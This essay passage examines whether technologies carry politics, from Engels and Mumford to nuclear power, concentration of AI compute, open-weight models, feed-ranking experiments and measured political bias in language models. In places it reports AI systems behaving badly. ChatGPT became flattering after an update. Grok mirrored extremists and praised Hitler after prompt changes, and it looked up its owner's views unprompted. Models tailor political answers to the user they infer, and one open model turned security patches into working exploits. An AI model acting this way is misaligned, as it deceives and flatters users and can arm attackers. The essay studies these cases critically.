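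Winner noticed that people who say a technology demands a particular kind of society often mean different things. Some hold that a technology requires an arrangement of power the way a car requires wheels. Others hold only that it is strongly compatible with one arrangement, making that arrangement easier without ruling out others. Winner also separated conditions inside a technical system, such as discipline among a ship's crew, from conditions in the society around it, such as how the ship's home country chooses its government. He used "requires" to mean practical necessity, and evidence can support or undermine a claim of that kind. As Longo and Coeckelbergh observe, an outsider can describe all these conditions empirically, so people can check old predictions against what happened.

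### Mills, ships and pyramids

In his short essay *On Authority* (1872), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels attacked anarchists who wanted to abolish all authority. He asked them to imagine that the workers had already taken over the factories. Cotton in a spinning mill would still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and a steam engine would still drive the machines, so everyone would have to keep the same hours. Railways would still need fixed times and someone to make final decisions, or trains would crash. On a ship in danger, everyone's life would still depend on instant obedience. Engels concluded that large-scale production requires some authority and subordination under any social system.

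Engels's argument proves less than its tone suggests. He defined authority as the imposition of another's will on ours, and he allowed that workers might settle questions through a delegate or, if possible, a majority vote. On that definition, anyone who loses a vote is under authority. Winner, summarising Engels, writes that the workers submit to "the persons in charge" and leaves out the vote. The anarchists had told Engels that an elected delegate merely carries out a commission, and he mocked them for changing the names of things. But workers who can dismiss their delegate have much more power than workers employed by an owner who can dismiss them.

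Engels also overestimated how much the steam engine determined. It required people to start work together, but it did not fix the length of the working day. In 1847 Parliament limited women and young people in British textile mills to ten hours a day, and the mills kept using steam. Electric motors later allowed each machine to run separately, so even the shared timetable was partly a result of the equipment of the time.

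Winner found a more careful version of the argument in *The Visible Hand*, the business historian Alfred Chandler's 1977 study of American companies. Chandler showed that railways needed a large staff of salaried managers to coordinate trains, track and repairs over long distances, which small family firms could not do. Governments and private companies have both run railways with such hierarchies, so Chandler's evidence shows that managers were needed but not who must appoint them. Winner worried that practical necessity would override every other kind of reason. People who argue that workers have a right to a say are told that this is "no way to run a railroad", which ends the discussion.

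The American critic Lewis Mumford (1964) argued in *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small in scale and stays under the direction of the craftsman or farmer who uses it. Authoritarian technics began with kingship in the fourth millennium BC, when rulers organised thousands of people into labour gangs and armies. Mumford called the inventors of nuclear bombs, rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his age. He thought modern people put up with the authoritarian system because of a "magnificent bribe", which lets everyone share the system's goods provided they want only what it supplies.

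The bribe is a serious challenge to any technoprogressive who cares only about sharing the gains, since people can be well supplied and still have no say. Mumford's history is less convincing. By his own account, the first authoritarian systems ran on forced labour because rulers with plenty of captives never bothered to invent machines, so the hierarchy came from the kings and not from the equipment. Small workshops weren't reliably democratic either. Slaves worked in Athenian potteries, although Mumford wrote that no slave-driver's whip had left its mark on the pottery of Athens. Still, he was closer to the technoprogressives than his vocabulary suggests, because he did not blame particular inventions and believed that democratic politics could redeem large areas of technology.

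### Bombs, reactors and solar panels

The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example, and a convincing one. Anyone who owns such a weapon has to keep it under a strict chain of command that outsiders cannot influence. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their governments range from India's elected one to North Korea's dictatorship, so the bomb does not determine the form of the state. But it still affects civilian government. An American president can order a nuclear strike without asking Congress, although the constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

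Critics of nuclear power in the 1970s expected it to change all of society. The environmentalist Denis Hayes wrote in 1977 that safe reliance on it might be possible only in a totalitarian state. Russell Ayres argued in a 1975 law review article that if power companies recycled plutonium as fuel, somebody might steal it, and governments would then demand background checks, covert surveillance and emergency searches. Winner shared this fear and thought people who expected better reactor design to remove the political problem were "dead wrong".

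Hayes's prediction has failed. France has drawn most of its electricity from reactors since the 1980s and recycles plutonium on an industrial scale, yet its governments still lose elections. South Korea opened its first commercial reactor under a dictatorship in 1978 and became a democracy about a decade later, while building more. Voters have also been able to reject nuclear power. Austrians rejected a finished plant in a 1978 referendum, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

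Ayres was partly right. Nuclear workers in many countries have to pass background checks, and a British law of 1976 let the constables who guard nuclear sites carry guns, although most British police do not. These measures have mostly not spread far beyond the plants. But there is no publicly known theft of enough plutonium for a bomb, so we don't know what a democratic government would do to find it. Elections have continued in countries with nuclear power, but that does not show that voters chose it. The French government committed itself to its large expansion in 1974 without a vote in parliament. Reactors seem to require guards and experts, and they suit secretive central planning, but they do not require an authoritarian state.

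Supporters of solar power made a weaker claim, that it was more compatible with democracy than coal, oil or nuclear power. They argued that communities could own and understand the equipment, and that it made far more sense to spread solar systems out than to build large central plants. Winner suspected that people would find a way to turn "this silk purse into a sow's ear", because the social results would depend on the hardware and institutions they chose.

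Events have supported Winner's caution. Chinese companies make more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels, and much of the polysilicon has come from Xinjiang, where investigators have reported forced labour. Large solar farms usually produce cheaper electricity than rooftops and now make up more than half of the world's solar capacity. But the advocates were partly right about ownership. About a third of Australian homes have rooftop panels, whereas hardly anyone could run a private coal plant. A panel also keeps working for decades whatever happens to its manufacturer, so a near-monopoly on panels gives less leverage than control of a gas pipeline.

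### Does AI concentrate power by its nature?

Large AI models might combine concentrated manufacture and dispersed use in the same way. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that this need for computing power carries a political value, centralisation, because tools that only a few people can make or use add to those people's power. Researchers without access to large machines have to choose other problems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which more data produces better models, which attract more users, who supply more data. It reports that five companies control the models on which countless other products depend, and that few states besides the United States and China have companies that can train on this scale.

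Ownership of the chips supports the argument. According to the research group Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called control over computation "fairly widely distributed", which was doubtful for AI chips even then. However, owners rent out their machines. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, so many other organisations can get computing power, but mostly by renting it.

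Cheaper chips have not opened the frontier to newcomers because the cost of keeping up with the leaders keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.49 times as much chip performance each year, but the computing power used to train leading models grows fivefold. The cost of a leading training run must therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to Epoch's own estimate of 3.5. If these rates lasted for five years, a leading run would cost roughly 500 times as much as now, while a run of today's size would cost about a seventh as much. Any fixed level of ability is therefore getting easier to reach, even though the frontier is not.

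It also costs less to follow the leading AI developers than to be one of them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments and unreleased models. A competitor who already knows which ideas worked can avoid much of that spending.

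*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) applies Winner's essay directly to AI. It accepts that very large general-purpose models need somebody to control enormous amounts of data, energy and infrastructure, but argues that powerful people at a few companies choose to build these "everything machines", which are unnecessary for many of the uses they advertise. The paper is right that they are often unnecessary, since a hospital that wants its notes transcribed does not need the world's strongest model. It says less about competition, which puts any single company that chooses restraint at a disadvantage. A large, highly centralised machine also does not have to belong to a large company. Some two dozen states jointly govern CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva.

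### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best evidence against the concentration argument is the spread of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured their lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows daily until a better open model arrives, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

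Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

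Raschka's method also measures only how long ago a closed model first passed an open model's score, which is narrower than what most readers will have in mind. He puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind because a closed model had passed its score that May. But SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, found that open models did not match OpenAI's GPT-4o, which also came out in May, until DeepSeek V3 in December. Someone who wants an open equivalent of today's best closed model should therefore expect to wait longer than 93 days. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons includes.

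Even so, all these estimates are under a year. They weaken the feedback-loop argument in particular, because Moonshot has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google. When its K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Opus 5.5, and above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Who can use a free model?

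A free model can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, worked out what a company would need to run it. K3 consists of 896 specialised sub-networks and uses only 16 at a time, but a server has to hold all 896 in fast memory to answer quickly. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips, which cost about 17 million yuan, or some $2.4 million, and draw nearly 45 kilowatts. Eight of Nvidia's largest chips are enough to load the model, but they serve fewer people.

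No household will buy this equipment, but a university, a city, a hospital group or a large trade union could. That is many more organisations than the handful of companies at the frontier. Everyone else can rent the model from whichever host they prefer, and hosts have to compete on price because they all offer the same model. An organisation with its own copy can adapt it, keep its data in-house and continue using it if the developer raises prices or goes bankrupt.

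Users of an open model cannot decide what the next one will be like. This matters more than it does with solar panels, because a ten-year-old panel still produces electricity nearly as well as a new one, whereas a two-year-old model is far behind its rivals. Users therefore depend on companies continuing to release open models, which companies do for their own reasons. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting subscribers three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies' machines serve that demand. Cloud companies also gain, as 快刀青衣 points out, so the owners of the chips are paid whether the model is open or closed. The two leading open developers are American and Chinese, so relying on them does little for other countries' independence.

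Openness also spreads dangerous abilities. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has called a world dominated by open weights "full AI communism" and a dystopia. His employer sells closed models, but there is a real problem behind his rhetoric, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update.

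### Keeping the technology and changing who controls it

If AI were like the atomic bomb, technoprogressives could not spread control of it. They could only try to make the few people in charge answer to voters, as democracies do with generals. They would also have to seriously consider rejecting AI, because Winner thought that the decision to adopt such a technology settles nearly everything.

The evidence suggests that training the best AI models requires great concentrations of money and chips, at least for now, while using and adapting slightly older ones does not. A programme to change who controls AI would therefore have to focus on training sites and chips, perhaps through public AI. But moving a data centre from a company to a ministry would change who controls it without dispersing that control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that governments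 which take control of computing power also concentrate power, and may entrench inequality, suppress dissent or fall under the influence of the companies they regulate.

Relying on open weights avoids that danger, but it requires a developer with a lasting reason to publish them and money for shared computing, so that people who cannot spend millions can still run the models. Open weights also make safety harder to enforce. If a government restricts only the leading closed models, people who want the same abilities without the restrictions may have to wait only a few months. If it restricts open models as well, it protects the companies whose power technoprogressives want to reduce.

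## What political choices are built into social media feeds and AI models?

A social media company has to put some posts above others, and a chatbot has to answer questions about abortion or Taiwan somehow, so the people who build these systems make political choices whether they mean to or not. Unlike the builders of Winner's Long Island bridges, they can change their work overnight for hundreds of millions of people and reverse the change the next day. Researchers can therefore give different versions to different people and compare the results, which nobody could do with the bridges.

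### What a feed rewards

Most large platforms rank posts by the reactions they expect. Software estimates how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or report each post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The weights reflect the designers' idea of a good post. In April 2023, six months after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter (now X) published its weights. A like was worth 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. The code also raised the scores of paying subscribers' posts, so users could pay for more reach.

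None of these numbers refers to politics. But people reply to posts that infuriate them as well as posts they enjoy, so a weight meant to encourage conversation can also reward provocation. Showing the newest posts first, as many critics would prefer, is also a choice, since it favours whoever posts most often.

Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, tested a newest-first feed with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. More than 20,000 consenting users took part on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. For three months, some got the newest-first feed and the rest kept the default. Those on the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they also saw fewer insults and slurs. Their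 political attitudes did not measurably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, companion experiments that cut posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also found no change in attitudes.

A later trial on X, run without the company's help, did find an effect. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either X's algorithmic feed or its newest-first feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the newest-first feed, so the trial measured the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

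Turning the algorithm on moved people to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they shifted by 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Turning the algorithm off changed none of these views. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

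Gauthier and colleagues explained the one-way effect by what people saw and whom they followed. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed, and liberal posts about 3% more likely. Posts from political activists were 27% more likely to appear, and posts from news organisations 58% less likely. People who turned the algorithm on began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their newest-first feeds too. Turning the algorithm off did not lead people to unfollow these accounts.

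The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the effect of turning the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had already chosen the newest-first feed. They were older and better educated than other users. Reweighting the sample to correct for this did not change the result, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may differ in ways that surveys don't record. The margins of error are also wide, and the true effect on views of the Trump investigations could be anywhere from about one to ten points.

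*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that kept X's algorithm but changed how much hostile political content people saw. The researchers' browser extension sent each participant's feed to an AI model, which checked political posts for eight kinds of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence. A post counted as hostile if it showed at least four. The 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, used X normally for three days in the summer of 2024. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds, added them to others' and left the remaining participants' feeds unchanged.

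People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States. The changes had no detectable effect on how much people used X, so a platform might be able to show fewer hostile posts without losing business, though a one-week trial could easily miss a small loss.

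### Why the feed trials disagree

The trials conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they changed different things. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both found that turning an algorithm off did not change people's views, and neither team found that switching feeds changed hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility, by directly altering how many hostile posts people saw. Switching to a newest-first feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced abuse but increased unreliable content, and these effects may have cancelled out.

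The platforms also differed. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, so its default feed was probably tamer than usual during the trial. X in 2023 had a different owner, different users and more political content. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows how long the warmth lasted. The extra anger and sadness people reported while scrolling did not show up in that survey.

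None of this proves that Musk tilted the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content years before he bought the company. A formula that rewards reactions could produce such a tilt by itself if conservative activists were better at provoking them. But intention matters less here than it did with Moses's bridges. Once researchers have measured the tilt, a company that leaves its weights alone has chosen to keep it. Reducing the hostility is also a political choice, because somebody has to decide whether a post that calls a politician a danger to democracy is partisan abuse or a fair warning. Piccardi and colleagues left that decision to a scoring rule and an AI model.

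### Where choices enter a language model

A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and several stages of its development shape its politics. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing. They then adjust its answers, a step called post-training, add instructions and filters, and decide who may use it and at what price.

China's state media show how politics can enter AI models through their training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of training text for wording that matched news articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, and in up to 24% of the documents mentioning particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government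 or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in place.

The researchers then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data, on additional state-scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, while the retrained one denied it and cited the country's "people's democracy". Waight and colleagues also had nine human judges compare commercial models' answers in Chinese and English without knowing which was which. The judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75% of comparisons. Other differences between Chinese and English writing may account for part of that gap, but the Llama experiment supports the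 role of state media. The bias could have arisen without anyone at an American AI company intending it.

Human ratings are a second way that politics can enter AI models. During post-training, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. In April 2025 OpenAI gave extra weight to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. People like to hear that they are right, including about politics, so a model trained on their approval can learn to agree with them.

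Some developers also write down principles for the model to follow. The AI company Anthropic published a list in 2023 and had its model use it to criticise and revise its own answers. Part of the list came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and one principle was to choose the answer least likely to offend a non-Western audience. Both are political commitments that the company chose, though many people would endorse them.

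*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training to find out which stage matters most. Bladon and Bent described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1, and all three Western models had moved against China. Six of the seven models shifted towards their maker's side.

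That pattern is only suggestive, since seven tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided one time in eight. The untrained models may also have had leanings that a choice between two letters did not reveal, as Bladon and Bent admit. Their title is therefore too strong. Waight and colleagues changed a model's answers by changing only its training data, and then put every version through the same English-language post-training. Both the training data and the post-training evidently affect a model's answers.

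Some filters run outside the model. In early 2025, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app saw it start to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and suggest another subject. People who downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines bypassed that filter, although the model itself often still avoided the question.

AI companies' prices and access rules affect who can use which models. In summer 2024 OpenAI cut off developers in mainland China, and that December it introduced a $200-a-month subscription with the fullest access to its strongest models, at ten times the price of its ordinary paid plan. A tenants' association may have to use the free version when arguing against a lobbying firm that can easily afford the subscription.

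### A few lines in Grok's instructions

The quickest way to change a model's politics is through its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. In February 2025, users discovered that the prompt for Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee, and the company removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up the supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The company said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts.

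In early July xAI added an instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Two days later Grok was praising Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted that instruction and many of the posts. In its apology, it blamed different instructions, which a code update had restored for 16 hours. Under these, Grok was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremists. xAI said the underlying language model had not changed.

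Changing a few lines of Grok's prompt was enough to change its politics, but not to control them precisely. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt. By 11 July, the changes had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mainly those about social issues such as abortion.

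Some of a model's political habits don't come from instructions. When xAI released Grok 4 that month, users noticed that it searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, nobody had told the model to do this. It had inferred that xAI made it, and looked up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then instructed it not to rely on the company's or Musk's stated beliefs.

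A system prompt stays easy to change, unlike the machines Winner wrote about. This helps anyone who wants to reform a chatbot, but it equally helps an owner who wants to make it serve their own interests, and the public has no say in either case. Publishing the prompt at least lets outsiders see when it changes.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. For instance, they asked a model to describe Edward Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets, then gave the description back to the same model in a new conversation and asked how its writer probably felt about him. Asking for descriptions is closer to how people use chatbots than asking for opinions in a questionnaire.

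American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was most favourable to people associated with equality and the environment, and an early version of Grok was most favourable to people associated with national sovereignty.

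The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. Language and country clearly made a difference, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came out close to Grok, and Meta's close to Gemini. Those similarities are hard to explain by company ideology. Buyl and colleagues say they did not try to identify causes, and they tested no model newer than 2024.

Other researchers rely on questionnaires, which usually place models on the left. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three standard sets of questions, and all six leaned left on all three. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of items. When the researchers added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican,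 the share fell to 14–43%, and every model moved to the Republican side. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%.

The models may have treated the plain questionnaire as coming from someone on the left. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer that person wanted, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. The models' accounts of their own reasons are weak evidence, but the way their answers shift with the user is stronger evidence. We can learn little about what a conservative user will see from a questionnaire that gives no sign of who is asking. La Banca (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* that Brazilian researchers found the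 same adaptation to the user in all 21 models they tested.

Forced-choice tests are also unreliable because models often prefer an option for its position in the list, and a change of wording can reverse an answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) describes a test of eight models under 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. Most came out left-wing and libertarian on average, but their positions shifted considerably with the details of the test. A single result is therefore almost useless as evidence of a model's politics, though an average over many versions has some value. According to *PoliticsBench* (2026), Westwood and colleagues used a different method in 2025 and also found a significant left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models they tested.

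Newer tests measure what models write. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from governing and opposition parties in 23 countries and asked nine models to respond to them in seven ways, including replying as if on X. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian parties and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. The team discarded cases where a model contradicted itself, so the results make the models look more consistent than they are.

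Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested AI models for bias that shows only when answers are compared. They gave models matching requests about opposite sides, such as praise or criticism of Obama and of Reagan, and had another AI model compare the tone of the two answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a long list of Christianity's harms when asked to attack it, but when asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and offered to discuss particular laws and movements. On a scale where 100% means equal treatment in tone, GPT-5.5 scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 47% and the newer Grok 4.3 only 25%. The highest and lowest of these four scores came from the same company's models, which is further evidence against the idea that a model just inherits its owner's views.

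The scores show that a model treats the two sides differently, but not which side it favours. They also depend on how topics are matched. Phan and colleagues pair Islam on the left with Christianity on the right, which reflects American arguments about religion rather than the views of most Muslims.

### Governments write their own rules

The United States and China both treat the politics of AI models as a matter for the state. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order on "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing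 Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's answers, with exceptions for national security systems.

Some of the complaints behind the order were reasonable. The order (Federal Register, 2025) cites a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races, which is the kind of unequal treatment that Phan and colleagues measure. In 2024 Google had suspended Gemini's pictures of people after Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, apparently because its developers had tried too hard to make the pictures diverse. But the order is not neutral itself, because it defines neutrality by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid, and so equates bias with one side's ideas.

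The order doesn't cover private sales, but its indirect effect could still be large, because a company may prefer one model that meets the federal requirements to two models. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship. Enforcement looks weak so far. In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies how to apply the order, and they had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. Two weeks after that deadline, Hickok (2026) complained on the legal website Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and requires little scrutiny of existing contracts.

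China's rules go much further, since they cover any generative AI service offered to its public. Measures in force since August 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages the country's image. A technical standard issued in 2024 sets out how to test for compliance. Developers must check a model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and 90% must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list has to include questions about China's political system, so a developer cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. Developers must also reject any source of training data in which more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful.

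Even these rules do not give every Chinese model the same politics. In Bladon and Bent's test, only Alibaba's model clearly favoured China after post-training, while three other Chinese models were near neutral or slightly against it. But the test used invented incidents between countries, which are less sensitive than Tiananmen or the Communist Party's leadership.

### Can a model be neutral?

AI models probably can't be completely politically neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues from political philosophy that the centre is a political position like any other, that saying nothing tends to help whoever is already winning, and that the wish to be neutral itself rests on values such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles, because the training text contains opinions and the human raters have their own. Buyl and colleagues add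 that the idea of neutrality depends on culture, so a government that enforces it can easily abuse it.

Some models are still more biased than others. Fisher and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality comes in degrees, and they describe eight ways to get closer to it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid the question, present all the reasonable views or label its own bias. A whole system can treat every user alike, match each user's politics or publish its leanings. The market can also include many models with different leanings. Each method has drawbacks. For example, refusing to answer doesn't help someone who needs to know their rights, and presenting every view can make unfounded claims look as credible as expert ones.

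Some of the methods also contradict one another. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment failed badly if neutrality means giving everybody the same answer, but did rather well if it means matching each user's politics. I don't expect any measurement to settle which is better, because it depends on whether people want a chatbot to be a reference book or an ally. Many seem to want an ally, and Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer models that reinforce their views. This preference is also a difficulty for Buyl and colleagues, who would rather protect a variety of models than enforce neutrality in each. Variety prevents one company from setting the political slant for everybody, but it may leave conservatives and progressives each with a chatbot that agrees with them.

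For contested questions of value, equal treatment is the most practical approximation, because outsiders can test it by swapping the sides in a request and comparing the answers. It also takes little training. Phan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on about 500 prompts for equal tone and 500 for equal helpfulness. Its tone score rose from 21% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score from 52% to 95%, higher than any of the leading models they tested. They needed both kinds of training because a model can keep an even tone by hedging about everything, or be equally helpful by writing propaganda for every side.

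Equal treatment is the wrong standard for questions of fact, because a model that gave equal weight to both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would be wrong. Someone therefore has to decide which questions are open and which requests are similar enough to be treated alike. The developer usually decides, although a few companies have experimented with asking the public to help draft a model's principles.

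## Can a technology be taken over and turned to other ends?

If the moulders' union had bought Cyrus McCormick's foundry in 1886, it would have acquired pneumatic machines that still let a firm make castings without skilled moulders. New owners inherit a technology's design along with the equipment, so if politics is built into designs, a change of owner may not be enough. But if designs have no politics, nobody has much reason to fight over them. Technoprogressives therefore need to explain how a design can favour one group now and a different group later.

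The fullest explanation comes from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology at Simon Fraser University who studied under the Marxist philosopher Herbert Marcuse.

### Why efficiency does not choose the design

Feenberg argues in *Democratic Rationalization* (first version 1992) that engineering problems usually have several workable solutions. Technical knowledge rules out the designs that fail, and people with their own interests and assumptions choose among the rest. Their choice becomes fixed in standards, regulations and engineers' habits. Feenberg calls the values fixed in this way the technical code. Later engineers treat the code as a plain fact about how to build the technology.

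Feenberg answers the objection that the most efficient design wins by arguing that efficiency depends on which costs people count. Suppose a thin-walled steamboat boiler costs $1,000 and a thick-walled one $1,400, and the thin one is 5 percentage points more likely to explode and do $20,000 of harm to passengers. The thin boiler is more efficient for an owner who doesn't have to pay for that harm. If the owner must pay, the extra risk adds $1,000 to the thin boiler's expected cost, which makes the thick one cheaper.

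American steamboat owners resisted safer boilers. Philadelphia consulted experts after several deadly explosions in 1816, and the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, but Congress passed no effective law until 1852. By then, according to Feenberg, steamboat accidents had killed 5,000 people. The law required safer equipment, and the accident rate fell sharply. People soon stopped counting thicker walls as a cost of safety, because they had come to see them as part of a proper boiler.

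Feenberg goes too far in concluding that such standards are not really a trade-off. Thick iron still costs more than thin iron, even after people stop comparing the prices. The 1852 law also brought in inspectors and licensed engineers, so better design was not the only reason boilers became safer. Even with the law in place, the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people.

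Feenberg's other example is child labour. In 1844 a British minister, Sir James Graham, told Parliament that shorter hours for women and children would be "fatal" to manufacturers facing foreign competition. Parliament restricted the hours, the industry survived, and later machinery was designed for adult workers who had been to school. The example shows that factories could adapt, but they had decades to do it, since British children worked half-days in the mills until after the First World War.

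Feenberg's title is a reply to the sociologist Max Weber, who expected modern societies to be increasingly subject to calculation and control from above. Feenberg thinks people can also rationalise a system from below, by forcing it to take account of needs that its designers left out. He calls this democratic rationalisation, and it includes union fights over safety in nuclear plants and neighbourhood campaigns over toxic waste. He puts more weight on people's initiative than on legal rights, which he thinks mean little without it.

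### How one bicycle won

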